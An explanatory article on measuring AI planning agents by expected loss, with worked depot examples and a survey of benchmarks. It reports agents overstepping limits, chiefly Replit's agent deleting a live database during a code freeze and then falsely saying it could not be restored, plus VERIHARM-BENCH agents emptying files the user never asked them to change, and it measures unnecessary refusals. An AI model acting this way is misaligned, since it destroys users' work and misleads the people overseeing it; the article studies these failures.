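# Measuring the reliability of AI planning agents by expected loss

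## What does it mean to measure a planning agent by its expected loss?

A planning agent is a system that chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal and may carry them out itself. Examples include software that draws up a delivery schedule, a robot that navigates a warehouse, and a language model that works through a series of operations on a computer. All of them have to act before the outcomes are known. To measure such an agent by its expected loss, a loss function first specifies how bad each possible outcome is. The expected loss is then the average loss from the outcomes its decisions lead to, over the tasks it will meet in use. A lower expected loss means a more reliable agent.

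The idea of measuring an agent by its expected loss comes from statistical decision theory, which treats drawing a conclusion from data as a choice with consequences. Wald (1950) gave the theory its general form in *Statistical Decision Functions*. His decision maker is a human experimenter who, much like a planning agent, can at each stage pay for more observations or stop and commit to a decision. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) applied the theory to planning systems built from large language models (LLMs), a text-producing kind of AI, in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*. They define reliability as "the quality of the terminal decision under a specified loss function", where the terminal decision is the system's final choice of action.

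### States, observations, actions and losses

Suppose a depot supplies shops overnight, and each evening a planning agent decides whether to send one extra delivery. Demand is high on 10% of nights and normal on the rest, but the agent does not know which it will be that night. Decision theorists call this hidden fact the *state* of the world.

The agent's *observation* is a forecast that either raises an alarm or doesn't. It raises an alarm on 80% of high-demand nights and a false alarm on 10% of normal ones. The agent's two possible *actions* are to send the extra delivery or not. A *policy*, which statisticians call a decision rule, assigns an action to every observation the agent might receive. The state and the action together produce an *outcome*, such as a shop with empty shelves.

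Real planning agents have the same parts on a larger scale. An LLM agent's observation may be a long record of user requests, retrieved documents and results from software tools. Its policy is whatever the model, its instructions and the surrounding program do with that record, rather than a written list. Many agents also observe more than once. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (2025) includes some methods in which the agent acts, takes in feedback and revises its plan, which suits settings where outcomes depend partly on chance and the agent sees only part of the state.

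The loss function gives every outcome a number for how bad it is. For a single decision, $L(s,a)$ is the loss from taking action $a$ in state $s$. At the depot, an extra delivery incurs a loss of 5 whatever happens, and a shortage on a high-demand night incurs a loss of 100.

| Action | Loss on a normal night | Loss on a high-demand night |
|---|---|---|
| No extra delivery | 0 | 100 |
| Extra delivery | 5 | 5 |

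Wald called the loss function a "weight function" and took it as given at the start of the analysis. In one of his examples, an inspector must accept or reject a factory lot after checking only a sample. If the inspector accepts the lot, the loss is zero as long as the share of defective units is at or below some limit, and above that limit it grows in proportion to the excess. If the inspector rejects a good lot, the loss is larger the better the lot was. A loss function can thus grade mistakes by their size. Wald also allowed functions that take only the values 0 and 1, and with such a 0–1 loss the expected loss is the failure rate.

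### Averaging the loss

Suppose we compare three planners. Planner A never sends the extra delivery, Planner B always sends it, and Planner C sends it exactly when the forecast gives an alarm.

Even someone who knew that tonight's demand would be high could not say what planner C will cost, because the forecast may or may not raise its alarm. The *risk function* averages over that uncertainty while holding the state fixed. For a policy $\delta$, which takes action $\delta(o)$ on seeing observation $o$, it is

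$$R(s,\delta)=\sum_o P(o\mid s)\,L(s,\delta(o)).$$

On a high-demand night, planner C has an 80% chance of an alarm, which leads to a loss of 5, and a 20% chance of silence, which leads to a loss of 100. Its risk is therefore 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 24. On a normal night, only a false alarm leads to a loss, so its risk is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Planner A has a risk of 0 on normal nights and 100 on high-demand nights, and planner B has a risk of 5 on both.

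These figures do not yet show which planner is best, because A does best when demand is normal and B does best when it is high. In decision theory, different policies usually do best in different conditions, and even a silly policy can be best in one of them. Nobel (2025), in *Decision Theory Basics*, gives the example of a statistician who must estimate an unknown number from one noisy measurement. If the true number is 3, no rule can beat ignoring the measurement and always answering "3". Planner A is similar, because no planner can beat it on nights when nothing goes wrong.

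To rank the planners one has to weigh the states against each other. Let $p(s)$ be the probability of state $s$. Then the expected loss of a policy is the average of its risk function:

$$r(\delta)=\sum_s p(s)\,R(s,\delta).$$

Statisticians call $p$ the prior, because it describes the states before any observation comes in. For an agent in service, the task distribution plays that part: how often each kind of task and condition occurs in use. Engineers know it as the operational profile. At the depot it consists of two numbers, 90% and 10%, and the results are

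- planner A: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10
- planner B: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5
- planner C: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 24 = 2.85

Planner C's expected loss of 2.85 per night is an average over many nights. Its loss on any one night is 0, 5 or 100. In 1,000 nights, we would expect 100 with high demand, of which the forecast catches 80, and 900 with normal demand, of which 90 bring a false alarm. Planner C therefore sends about 170 extra deliveries, for a loss of 850, and has about 20 shortages, for a loss of 2,000. The total is 2,850, or 2.85 per night.

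An older alternative to averaging over the task distribution is to judge each policy by its maximum risk, which is its risk in the worst state. On that measure planner B comes first with 5, ahead of C with 24 and A with 100. Wald thought it generally reasonable to minimise the maximum risk when no prior exists or when the experimenter does not know it, and he expected this to be common. A depot is in a better position than many of his experimenters because similar nights recur and it can count them. An agent starting on a kind of work nobody has logged is closer to the position Wald had in mind, and its expected loss has to be calculated from a guess about which tasks it will meet.

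### The best that any planner could do

Whether 2.85 is a good result depends on what was possible. To find out, one can take the evening's decision from the agent's side. The forecast has come in, and the question is which action has the lower expected loss in the light of it. This quantity is the *posterior expected loss*:

$$\rho(a\mid o)=\sum_s P(s\mid o)\,L(s,a).$$

Here $P(s\mid o)$ is the probability of the state once the agent has seen the observation, which we can estimate from the counts over 1,000 nights. An alarm occurs on 170 nights, and demand is high on 80 of them, or 47%. After an alarm, the posterior expected loss is therefore about 47 without the extra delivery and 5 with it. On the other 830 nights there is no alarm, and demand is high on only 20 of them, or 2.4%. The posterior expected loss is then about 2.4 without the delivery and still 5 with it. The better choice is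 to send the delivery only after an alarm, as planner C does. More generally, sending the delivery has the lower posterior expected loss whenever the probability of high demand is above 5%, because the expected loss without it is 100 times that probability.

An action that minimises the posterior expected loss is a Bayes decision, and a policy that takes such an action on every observation is a Bayes rule. It may seem too easy that one can treat each observation separately and still end up with the best policy overall. The lecture notes *Statistical Decision Theory* contain a short proof. One rewrites the expected loss of a policy as a sum over observations,

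$$r(\delta)=\sum_o P(o)\,\rho(\delta(o)\mid o),$$

and notices that each term involves only the action chosen for that one observation. Since no $P(o)$ is negative, making every term as small as possible makes the sum as small as possible. This saves an enormous amount of work. With two actions and twenty possible forecasts there are more than a million policies to compare, but only twenty choices between two actions.

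The depot problem has two observations and two actions, so it has exactly four deterministic policies, few enough to check every one. They are A, B, C and a perverse policy that sends the delivery only when the forecast is quiet.

| Policy | Risk, normal night | Risk, high-demand night | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: never send | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| B: always send | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C: follow the forecast | 0.5 | 24 | 2.85 |
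| Do the opposite of the forecast | 4.5 | 81 | 12.15 |

The perverse policy is worse than C on both kinds of night, so no task distribution could make it better than C. Statisticians call such a policy inadmissible. Planners A and B are both admissible here, which shows that admissibility is a weak guarantee.

Nor would it help to let a planner toss a coin. A random choice between two actions has a posterior expected loss somewhere between the losses of the two, and so never below the smaller one. Ao and colleagues prove this in general form, which matters for LLM agents because their outputs usually contain some randomness. The lowest expected loss that any planner could reach with this forecast is therefore 2.85. That minimum is the *Bayes risk*:

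$$r^*=\min_\delta r(\delta)=\sum_o P(o)\,\min_a \rho(a\mid o).$$

The right-hand side is 0.17 × 5 for the nights with an alarm plus 0.83 × 2.41 for the quiet ones. The total is 2.85, the same as in the table.

Without a forecast, the planner would assign every evening the same 10% chance of high demand. Sending the delivery would give a loss of 5, and not sending it would give an expected loss of 10. The Bayes risk without the forecast is therefore 5, and planner B attains it.

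The term "Bayes risk" has two meanings in the literature. Nobel uses it for the averaged risk $r(\delta)$ of any given rule and calls the minimum over rules the "optimal Bayes risk". The course notes *Decision Theory and Bayesian Methods* follow the same usage, under which planner A has a Bayes risk of 10. *Statistical Decision Theory* and the paper by Ao and colleagues use "Bayes risk" for the minimum. *Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory* uses "Bayesian risk" for the risk of one estimator and "Bayes risk" for the lowest value over all estimators. From here on, Bayes risk means the minimum, and planner A has an expected loss of 10.

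Ao and colleagues measure reliability by the Bayes risk because they want to compare system designs by the information that reaches the final decision. The Bayes risk describes how well an ideal decision maker could do with that information. An actual agent may do much worse, so scoring it requires its own expected loss.

An agent's *excess loss*, $r(\delta)-r^*$, is the part of its expected loss that better decisions could remove without better information. It is never negative. With the forecast available, the excess loss is 7.15 for planner A, 2.15 for planner B, and zero for planner C. Planner C still runs short on about 20 nights in 1,000, but no policy using the same forecast could avoid those shortages and have a lower expected loss.

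Excess loss is also convenient because evaluators who disagree about where zero loss lies will still agree on it. Wald counted a decision as correct when its loss was zero, but the depot's table assigns a loss of 5 even to a delivery that was plainly right. To follow Wald, one could subtract from each entry the loss of the best action in that state. The expected losses would then fall to 9.5, 4.5 and 2.35. Each drops by 0.5, so the ranking and the excess losses don't change.

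### From one decision to a whole plan

The depot's agent makes one choice a night, but a planning agent usually makes many, and the early ones affect what the later ones can achieve. The definition carries over if the loss attaches to the whole *trajectory*, the complete run of states, observations and actions from the beginning of a task to its end. Writing $\tau$ for a trajectory and $L(\tau)$ for its loss, the expected loss of a policy is

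$$r(\delta)=\mathbb{E}_\delta\,[L(\tau)],$$

where the average runs over the tasks the agent may receive, over chance events during each task, and over any randomness in the agent itself.

Wald's theory already included most of this. It defines risk as the expected loss from the terminal decision plus the expected cost of the experimentation before it. Wald compared an experimenter who always takes nine measurements with one who takes four, stops if their average is clearly above or below zero, and otherwise takes the other five. With a suitable threshold, the second experimenter reaches conclusions of practically the same quality at a lower expected cost. A loss function based only on the final conclusion would not reflect this saving.

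Ao and colleagues assign loss only to the final action, apart from a penalty for handing a case to a human reviewer. This suits a system that produces a finished plan or answer, but it is less suitable for an agent that moves stock, sends messages or overwrites files before its last step, because those actions cause losses of their own even when the task ends well.

Sometimes the loss on a trajectory is just the sum of the losses along the way. If the depot's nights are independent and their losses add up, planner C's expected loss over a week is 7 × 2.85 = 19.95. But suppose the depot plans two nights at a time, and a shop that runs short on both nights cancels its contract, which adds 1,000 to the loss. Planner A leaves a shop short on both nights with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so possible cancellation adds 10 to its expected two-night loss of 20, for a total of 30. Planner B never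 leaves a shop short, so its expected loss stays at 10. Planner C leaves a shop short on a given night with probability 0.02, so possible cancellation adds only 0.4 to its expected loss of 5.7, for a total of 6.1.

But Planner C is no longer the best possible planner. After a shortage on the first night, a second one would add 1,100 to the loss instead of 100. Even when the forecast is quiet, a 2.4% chance of a second shortage adds about 26 to the expected loss, far more than the 5 that a delivery adds. A planner that follows the forecast but always sends the extra delivery after a shortage has an expected loss of about 5.74, which is the Bayes risk of the two-night problem. Planner C makes the right choice for each night taken alone, but it has an excess loss of 0.36 because it ignores what happened the night before.

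Minimising posterior expected loss still works after this change. The observation has to include everything the agent has seen so far, and the loss has to include everything that may still follow from the action, assuming the agent chooses well from then on. With two nights and two actions, one can do the calculation by hand. For a long task with many possible actions, the number of trajectories grows so fast that an exact calculation is usually infeasible. The Bayes risk still defines the best possible result, but usually nobody has computed it.

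### What the figure depends on

Planner C's expected loss of 2.85 depends on the planner and also on the loss function, the task distribution and the information available. Comparing two agents by expected loss means little unless those last three are the same for both.

A different loss function can change the ranking of the planners even if their behavior stays the same. If the loss from a shortage were 20 instead of 100, planner A would lose 2 a night on average and rank ahead of planner B, which would still lose 5.

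The task distribution can have the same effect. On a route where demand is high on 30% of nights, planner C's expected loss rises to 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 24 = 7.55, and planner B, whose expected loss is still 5, becomes the better choice. *Decision Theory and Bayesian Methods* gives an everyday example of a commuter who can cycle, drive, take public transit or stay at home. Each option's losses in rain and in sun stay the same. The bicycle has the lowest expected loss if sun is 90% likely, public transit if rain and sun are equally likely, and the car if rain is 90% likely. Staying at home is never best, because driving has a lower loss in either weather.

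Information differs from the other two because more of it cannot raise the Bayes risk, since a decision maker can always ignore what it does not need. Ao and colleagues prove that when information passes through a summary or a relay that adds nothing new about the task, the Bayes risk given the resulting message is at least as high as the Bayes risk given the original. At the depot, the Bayes risk is 5 with no forecast and 2.85 with the present one. A perfect forecast would lower it to 0.5, because the depot would order an extra delivery only on the one night in ten that needs it.

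This also affects what we can infer about the agent from a given loss. Planner B loses 5 a night whether or not a forecast exists. At a depot without a forecast, none of that loss is excess, so a cleverer planner would do no better, and the depot would have to buy a forecast to reduce the loss. At a depot that already has the forecast, 2.15 of the nightly loss is excess, and a planner that reads the forecast would avoid it.

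## How does expected loss differ from accuracy and the probability of success?

Most published results for planning agents give the share of tasks on which the agent succeeded, known as accuracy or the success rate, and do not mention losses. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which a benchmark supplies $N$ tasks, the agent attempts each one, and a checking program returns $s_i=1$ if task $i$ ended correctly and $s_i=0$ if it did not. Accuracy is the average of these scores.

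Accuracy is also an expected loss, for one particular loss function. With a 0–1 loss, the loss on task $i$ is $1-s_i$, so the average loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-s_i)=1-\text{accuracy}.$$

An agent with 90% accuracy has an expected 0–1 loss of 0.1 on the benchmark's tasks, and the most accurate agent always has the lowest expected 0–1 loss. That agent is guaranteed to have the lowest loss that a user would care about only if all failures are equally bad and successes have no side effects that matter. Accuracy doesn't capture these differences because the checking program gives every failure a 0 and every run that ends in the right state a 1, whatever else the agent did on the way.

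### Failure-free operation

Engineers usually define the reliability of software as the probability that it runs without failure for a stated time in a stated environment. Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues explain in *Reliability* that a failure here is any departure from what the user requires, and that the environment includes the operational profile. This definition, too, is a case of the 0–1 loss. Let the trajectory cover the whole period up to time $t$, and let the loss be 1 if there are any failures during it, whether one or ten, and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is then $1-R(t)$, where $R(t)$ is the reliability.

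The *hazard rate* $z(t)$ is the rate at which failures occur at time $t$ in systems that have not failed yet. It determines the reliability through

$$R(t)=e^{-\int_0^t z(x)\,dx}.$$

According to Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues, a more common measure for software is the *failure intensity*, the expected number of failures per unit of time. This is also an expected loss, with each failure counted as a loss of 1. At the depot, planner C leaves a shop short on 2% of nights. Over 30 nights, the probability of no shortage is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, and the expected number of shortages is 0.6. Neither figure would change if a shortage cost the depot ten times as much.

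### Planning against a deadline

Planning research has its own versions of the engineering definition of reliability. *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications* (Chen, Bastani and Tsao, 1995) defines the reliability of a planner that must meet deadlines as the probability that, for each request it receives, the system both plans and executes a response in time. In one of the paper's examples, a combat aircraft's software must find a route past enemy radars and fly it before a deadline.

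Planning time has two opposite effects on this probability. A longer search tends to find a better route, on which radar is less likely to detect the aircraft, but it also uses up time that the aircraft needs for flying. Let $t_p$ be the planning time, $t_e$ the execution time and $t_R$ the deadline, and let $f(t_p,t_e)$ be the probability density of the two times. One can then write the reliability for a single mission as

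$$R=\int_0^{t_R}\!\int_0^{t_R-t_p} R_{\text{hardware}}(t_p,t_e)\,R_{\text{software}}(t_p,t_e)\,f(t_p,t_e)\,dt_e\,dt_p.$$

After $t_p$ minutes of planning, only $t_R-t_p$ minutes remain before the deadline, so the limits of the integral exclude any run that needs more time. The two $R$ factors are the probabilities that the equipment and the software work throughout a mission with those times.

For a system that carries out many missions, Chen, Bastani and Tsao separate three causes of software failure. Bugs become rarer during testing as engineers remove them. Heuristic failures, in which a bug-free search settles for a poor plan, continue at a constant rate because they come from the planning method itself. Missed deadlines also continue at a constant rate, though a faster computer would reduce them. If the probabilities of the three per mission are $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$,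 the probability of completing $N$ missions without a software failure is

$$(1-\lambda_1)^N(1-\lambda_2)^N(1-\lambda_3)^N\approx e^{-(\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3)N}.$$

They considered this too pessimistic, since a slightly poor route is often good enough. So they gave each heuristic failure a level between 0 and 1, and counted these failures as a system failure only when their levels added up to more than a limit. The probability of surviving $N$ missions is then $e^{-(\lambda_1+\lambda_3)N}$ times the probability that the total is within the limit.

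To test the model, they simulated a ground vehicle that had two minutes to plan and drive a route past three radars. The level of a heuristic failure was the probability that radar would detect the vehicle, and the limit was 1. They ran 10,000 missions with each of two search methods. A* works out the best complete route before the vehicle moves. RTA* chooses one stretch of road, drives it and then plans the next, so it misses fewer deadlines but takes worse routes. The vehicle was more reliable with RTA* up to about 2,600 missions and with A* beyond that, because RTA* built up radar exposure faster. By that point reliability had fallen to about 0.8, which they considered unacceptable for a real-time system, so RTA* remained a reasonable choice. They noted that the crossover would move under a different definition of failure.

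The failure levels work like a graded loss, but the limit turns their sum back into a yes-or-no result, so which method is better can depend on the number of missions. If the loss were instead the sum of the levels plus a fixed amount for each missed deadline, the method with the lower expected loss over one mission would also have the lower expected loss over 3,000.

### Plans that are safe enough

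Goldman and Boddy (2013) made the probability of success a target for the planner in *Epsilon-Safe Planning*, a 1994 paper that went online in 2013. The user chooses a small number $\epsilon$, and the planner looks for a plan that reaches the goal with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. Any plan whose expected 0–1 loss is at most $\epsilon$ is therefore acceptable.

Such a plan is a tree that splits wherever an action has more than one possible outcome. In the simplest version, the planner multiplies the probabilities of the outcomes along each path to the goal and adds up the results to get the probability of success. It can calculate an upper bound on this probability before the plan is complete, which lets it work on the most promising branch first and leave out branches too unlikely to matter.

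The multiplication assumes that the outcomes are independent, which can be badly wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a driver plans a skiing trip when there is a 10% chance of a blizzard. Each road has a 10% chance of being clear in a blizzard and a 99.9% chance otherwise, so the road to the nearest resort is clear with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.999, or about 91%. A second branch of the plan sends the driver to another resort if that road is blocked. If the two roads were independent, this branch would raise the plan's probability of success by about 8 percentage points, to 99%. But a blocked road usually means a blizzard, which has probably blocked the other road too, so the branch adds only about 1 point, for a total of 92%. With $\epsilon$ = 5%, a planner that assumed independence would therefore accept a plan that fails 8% of the time. To avoid this, Goldman and Boddy also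 describe a planner that builds a probability model of shared causes, like the weather, along with the plan.

Goldman and Boddy mention a third option, for a skier with plenty of money, which is to fly to Switzerland. An $\epsilon$-safe planner might well add that flight to reach 95%, but it cannot weigh the airfare against a lost weekend of skiing. Goldman and Boddy knew of this limitation and accepted it. They call planning by expected utility, which is expected loss with the sign reversed, "in an ideal sense, the Right Thing", but nobody could translate a planner's goals into utilities without human help. They note that engineers of risky systems often set a limit on the probability of failure when they cannot or do not want to specify utilities.

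### Different measures, different winners

All of these definitions require someone to decide what counts as a failure. The depot could define it in at least two ways, as a night when a shop runs short or as a wrong decision by the planner. A decision is correct if the planner sends the extra delivery when demand is high and doesn't send it otherwise. Here are the three planners' results on both measures, with their expected losses.

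| Planner | Nights without a shortage | Correct decisions | Expected loss per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: never send | 90% | 90% | 10 |
| B: always send | 100% | 10% | 5 |
| C: follow the forecast | 98% | 89% | 2.85 |

Each planner comes first on one measure. B has the most nights without failure because it never leaves a shop short. It would satisfy any $\epsilon$ the depot set, but this measure doesn't count the nine in ten deliveries that nobody needed. A makes the most correct decisions, simply because demand is usually normal.

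The comparison between A and C is more worrying because their accuracies, 90% and 89%, are nearly equal. In 1,000 nights, A makes 100 wrong decisions and C makes 110. But all of A's mistakes are shortages, while 90 of C's are only unneeded deliveries. A benchmark that reported only accuracy would rank A slightly above C, although A's losses are about three and a half times as high.

### When accuracy and expected loss must agree

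The two measures are easier to compare after again subtracting the loss of the best action in each state. A correct decision at the depot then has a loss of zero, an unneeded delivery has a loss of 5, and a missed high-demand night has a loss of 95. Call the last two losses $f$ and $m$. The expected losses are $0.1m$ for A, $0.9f$ for B and $0.02m+0.09f$ for C. If $m$ and $f$ were equal, the ranking would be A, C, B, the same as by accuracy. But C has a lower expected loss than A once $m$ is more than 1.125 times $f$, so choosing by accuracy gives the wrong planner even if a missed high-demand night is only slightly worse than an unneeded delivery.

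More generally, the rankings must agree whenever one can write the loss as

$$L(s,a)=g(s)+b\cdot\mathbf{1}[a\text{ is wrong in }s],\qquad b>0.$$

The expected loss is then the average of $g$ plus $b\,(1-\text{accuracy})$, and the average of $g$ is the same for every agent that faces the same tasks. The loss may therefore be larger on some tasks than on others, as long as getting a task wrong always adds the same amount, $b$.

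Accuracy and expected loss also agree if one agent makes fewer mistakes of every kind. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) shows this for agents that revise their work after criticism. Such an agent can undo correct work because of mistaken criticism, or it can fail to make a correction that valid criticism called for. Let $u$ be how often mistaken criticism leads the agent to undo correct work, and $v$ how often it fails to make the right correction after valid criticism. If these mistakes cost $c_u$ and $c_v$, and a fraction $q$ of the criticism is mistaken, the expected cost is

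$$q\,u\,c_u+(1-q)\,v\,c_v.$$

A method that lowers $u$ or $v$ without raising the other lowers the expected cost for every choice of positive costs and every $q$ between 0 and 1. A method that lowers the average of $u$ and $v$ but raises one of them may raise the expected cost. At the depot, for example, if a better forecast predicted 85% of high-demand nights and gave false alarms on 8% of normal ones, a planner that followed it would beat C on both accuracy and expected loss, whatever a shortage cost.

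A very large gap in accuracy can also determine which planner has the higher expected loss. At the depot, the worst mistake is 19 times as bad as the mildest. If one planner's error rate is more than 19 times another's, the first planner must have the higher expected loss, even if all its mistakes are the mildest kind and all the other's are the worst. Error rates of leading agents on the same benchmark rarely differ that much.

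Real systems can have similar accuracy and still differ in the kinds of mistakes they make. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 language models on 15,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, which the model should have declined or asked to have clarified. The benchmark assigns a penalty to each mistake, although it tests answers to questions and not plans. To set the penalties for wrong answers, the researchers showed language models four questions at a time, asked which would have the most and least serious consequences if answered wrongly, and fitted a scale to the choices. A correct answer or a justified refusal earns 1, an unnecessary refusal loses 2, and a wrong answer loses the penalty set for that question. The final score runs from 0 for the worst possible system to 1 for the best.

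Claude Haiku 4.5 and MiMo V2.5 both handled about 71% of all the questions correctly, but Haiku scored 0.67 and MiMo 0.75. Nearly all of Haiku's mistakes were wrong answers, while about a third of MiMo's were unnecessary refusals, which generally cause a smaller loss. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 75% of the answerable questions right and the older GPT-5 only 61%, but Sol scored slightly lower because it also answered many questions that it should have declined. The sizes of the losses are debatable because they come mostly from language models' judgement, with human checks on a sample.

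### Joining probability to severity

Risk analysts faced the same problem with nuclear reactors and other hazardous technology. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, start from three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They define risk as the full set of answers,

$$R=\{(s_i,p_i,x_i)\},$$

in which each scenario $s_i$ has a probability $p_i$ and an amount of damage $x_i$. For planner C, the set has three members. With a probability of 81% the planner sends nothing and no shop runs short, for a loss of 0. With a probability of 17% it sends a delivery, for a loss of 5, and with a probability of 2% there is a shortage, for a loss of 100.

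The other measures can be calculated from this list. The probability of failure is the sum of the probabilities of the scenarios that count as failures. The expected loss is the sum, over all scenarios, of each scenario's probability times its damage. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an online engineering textbook, presents expected loss as a common measure of risk. But neither number is enough to reconstruct the list.

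Kaplan and Garrick object to multiplying probability by consequence, because a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can have the same product. They prefer to define risk as "probability and consequence". Instead of an average, they draw a curve that shows how likely the damage is to reach or exceed each level. For planner C, the curve shows a 19% chance of losing at least 5 and a 2% chance of losing 100. Their objection counts against expected loss when rare, severe outcomes matter more than the average shows. It counts even more against accuracy, which leaves out the damage altogether.

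They also address the complaint that a risk analysis never lists the scenarios nobody thought of. They propose adding a category for all other scenarios and estimating its probability from the available evidence. The same complaint applies to benchmarks, because the test for a successful task checks only what its writer thought of.

### Success with side effects

*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a test can miss. It looks for "harmful success", in which a coding agent completes a harmless task but does unintended damage in the process. In one example, the user asks for a script that appends one file to another, renumbers the lines, and can be run again without adding the same content twice. The agent meets the last requirement by emptying the source file, which the user never asked it to change. The test checks only the merged file, so the agent passes.

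The researchers began with 200 shell-scripting tasks that already had tests for correct completion. For each task, a language model slightly changed the wording, leaving something vague or giving the agent more discretion. The model also wrote a hidden test for a particular harm the new wording might lead to. An agent then attempted the task. If it passed the original test and caused the harm, the researchers kept the task as a candidate. If not, the model revised its proposal, with up to five attempts in all. This produced 1,046 candidates, and the benchmark consists of the 150 that language-model judges rated highest.

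They then tested four stronger agents that had played no part in the construction. "Safe success" means that the agent completed the task without causing the harm in question.

| Agent | Task accuracy | Safe success | Runs with the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 41.1% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 44.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 35.6% | 57.7% |
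| Average | 95.1% | 37.0% | 60.7% |

The most accurate agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had the lowest rate of safe success. Suppose that an unfinished task has a loss of 1 and a harm has a loss of $h$. The expected loss is then $0.013+0.733h$ for Opus 4.8 and $0.047+0.533h$ for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Sol has the lower expected loss when $h$ is above 0.17. The more accurate agent is therefore the better of the two only if one would accept about six harms to avoid one unfinished task.

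These rates do not describe ordinary use, because the researchers selected for tasks in which weaker agents tended to cause harm. Some of the tasks may also be faulty, since human reviewers judged 84% of a sample of 25 to be valid. Safe success takes side effects into account, but its harm test is yes-or-no, so a wiped log file counts the same as exposed credentials. Chen, Wei and colleagues suggest weighting harms by severity in future work.

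*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) grades every run twice. The task's own test decides whether the agent succeeded, and another program records which of seven kinds of failure occurred. A run can pass the test and still have recorded failures. The "cost" in the title is a fall in the pass rate, so the study does not assign a loss to each failure.

### One failure that mattered more than the rest

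In July 2025, Replit's AI coding agent deleted a live database. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had been using the agent to build an application. Beatrice Nolan reported in Fortune (2025) that the deletion happened during a code freeze, when the agent was supposed to change nothing. SaaStr reported losing 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, and said the agent had been warned eleven times in capital letters not to make changes.

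This event would barely change the agent's success rate. If the agent had carried out 999 other requests correctly, its accuracy would be 99.9%, whether the one failure was this deletion or a misspelt button label. But for the user, the harm from the deletion could easily outweigh the benefit of everything else the agent did that week.

The size of the loss also depended on more than the agent's decision. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that Replit used the same database for previews, testing and live data at the time, so a command that might have cleared some test records destroyed real ones. The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. If he had believed it, the loss might have been permanent. He recovered the data himself, but heise online still put his loss at around 100 hours of work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the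 company would separate development databases from live ones. The same wrong command would then do far less damage, so the expected loss would fall even if the agent made just as many mistakes.

*« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026), an article on the French news site Numerama, reports a similar, later case from April 2026. The founder of the company PocketOS lost three months of customer data in nine seconds and blamed an AI coding agent. We cannot tell from two incidents how often agents do this, and without the frequency we cannot calculate an expected loss. But the incidents do show that the losses from a single type of agent can range from almost nothing to months of lost records.

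### Why accuracy is still in use

To measure an agent's accuracy on coding tasks, an evaluator only has to know whether its code passes the tests. To calculate its expected loss, someone also has to decide how bad each kind of failure is, and the answer differs between a student's practice project and a hospital's patient records. The makers of a public benchmark do not know who will use the agent or for what, so any losses they assigned would be wrong for many readers.

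Success rates are also easy to compare across tasks. A success rate of 80% has the same literal meaning for route planning as for software repair, while a loss of 2.85 can't be interpreted without knowing the depot's loss scale. Others can also repeat the measurement of success rate without first agreeing on a loss function.

*AI Agent Systems* keeps the success rate as its primary measure but considers a single figure insufficient, and recommends also reporting others, such as completion time and the number of steps. Some researchers go further and publish profiles of a dozen metrics. For a buyer with a particular use in mind, a count of failures by type would often be more useful. If the depot knew that planner C misses a needed delivery on 2% of nights and sends an unneeded one on 9%, it could calculate the expected loss from its own costs, which it cannot do from an accuracy of 89% alone.

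## How does expected loss differ from robustness, consistency and calibration?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) published a profile of twelve metrics in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They surveyed the safety standards of industries such as aviation, nuclear power and rail, and found four concerns in all of them, which they call consistency (whether a system behaves the same way every time), robustness (whether it copes when conditions change), predictability (whether its operators can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety (how much harm its failures do). Improving an agent's consistency, robustness or predictability doesn't necessarily lower its expected loss, which can also fall while all three stay the same. How closely expected loss is connected to these three depends on the loss function, the task distribution and what people do with the agent's results.

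### Twelve metrics and fifteen models

| Property | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Trajectory, by type | Whether repeated runs use the same mix of actions |
| Consistency | Trajectory, by order | Whether they take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How little the time, money and number of calls vary |
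| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | The same, when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same, when the user words the instructions differently |
| Predictability | Calibration | The match between stated confidence and success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure |
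| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity on tasks where it breaks one |

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The consistency score is the average of the outcome, trajectory and resource scores. The robustness score is the average of its three metrics, and the predictability score is the Brier score alone. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately.

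Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds. It succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the right state. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times. It then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with faults in a fifth of its tool calls, and with unfamiliar data formats. After each task, it rated its confidence in the result from 0 to 100.

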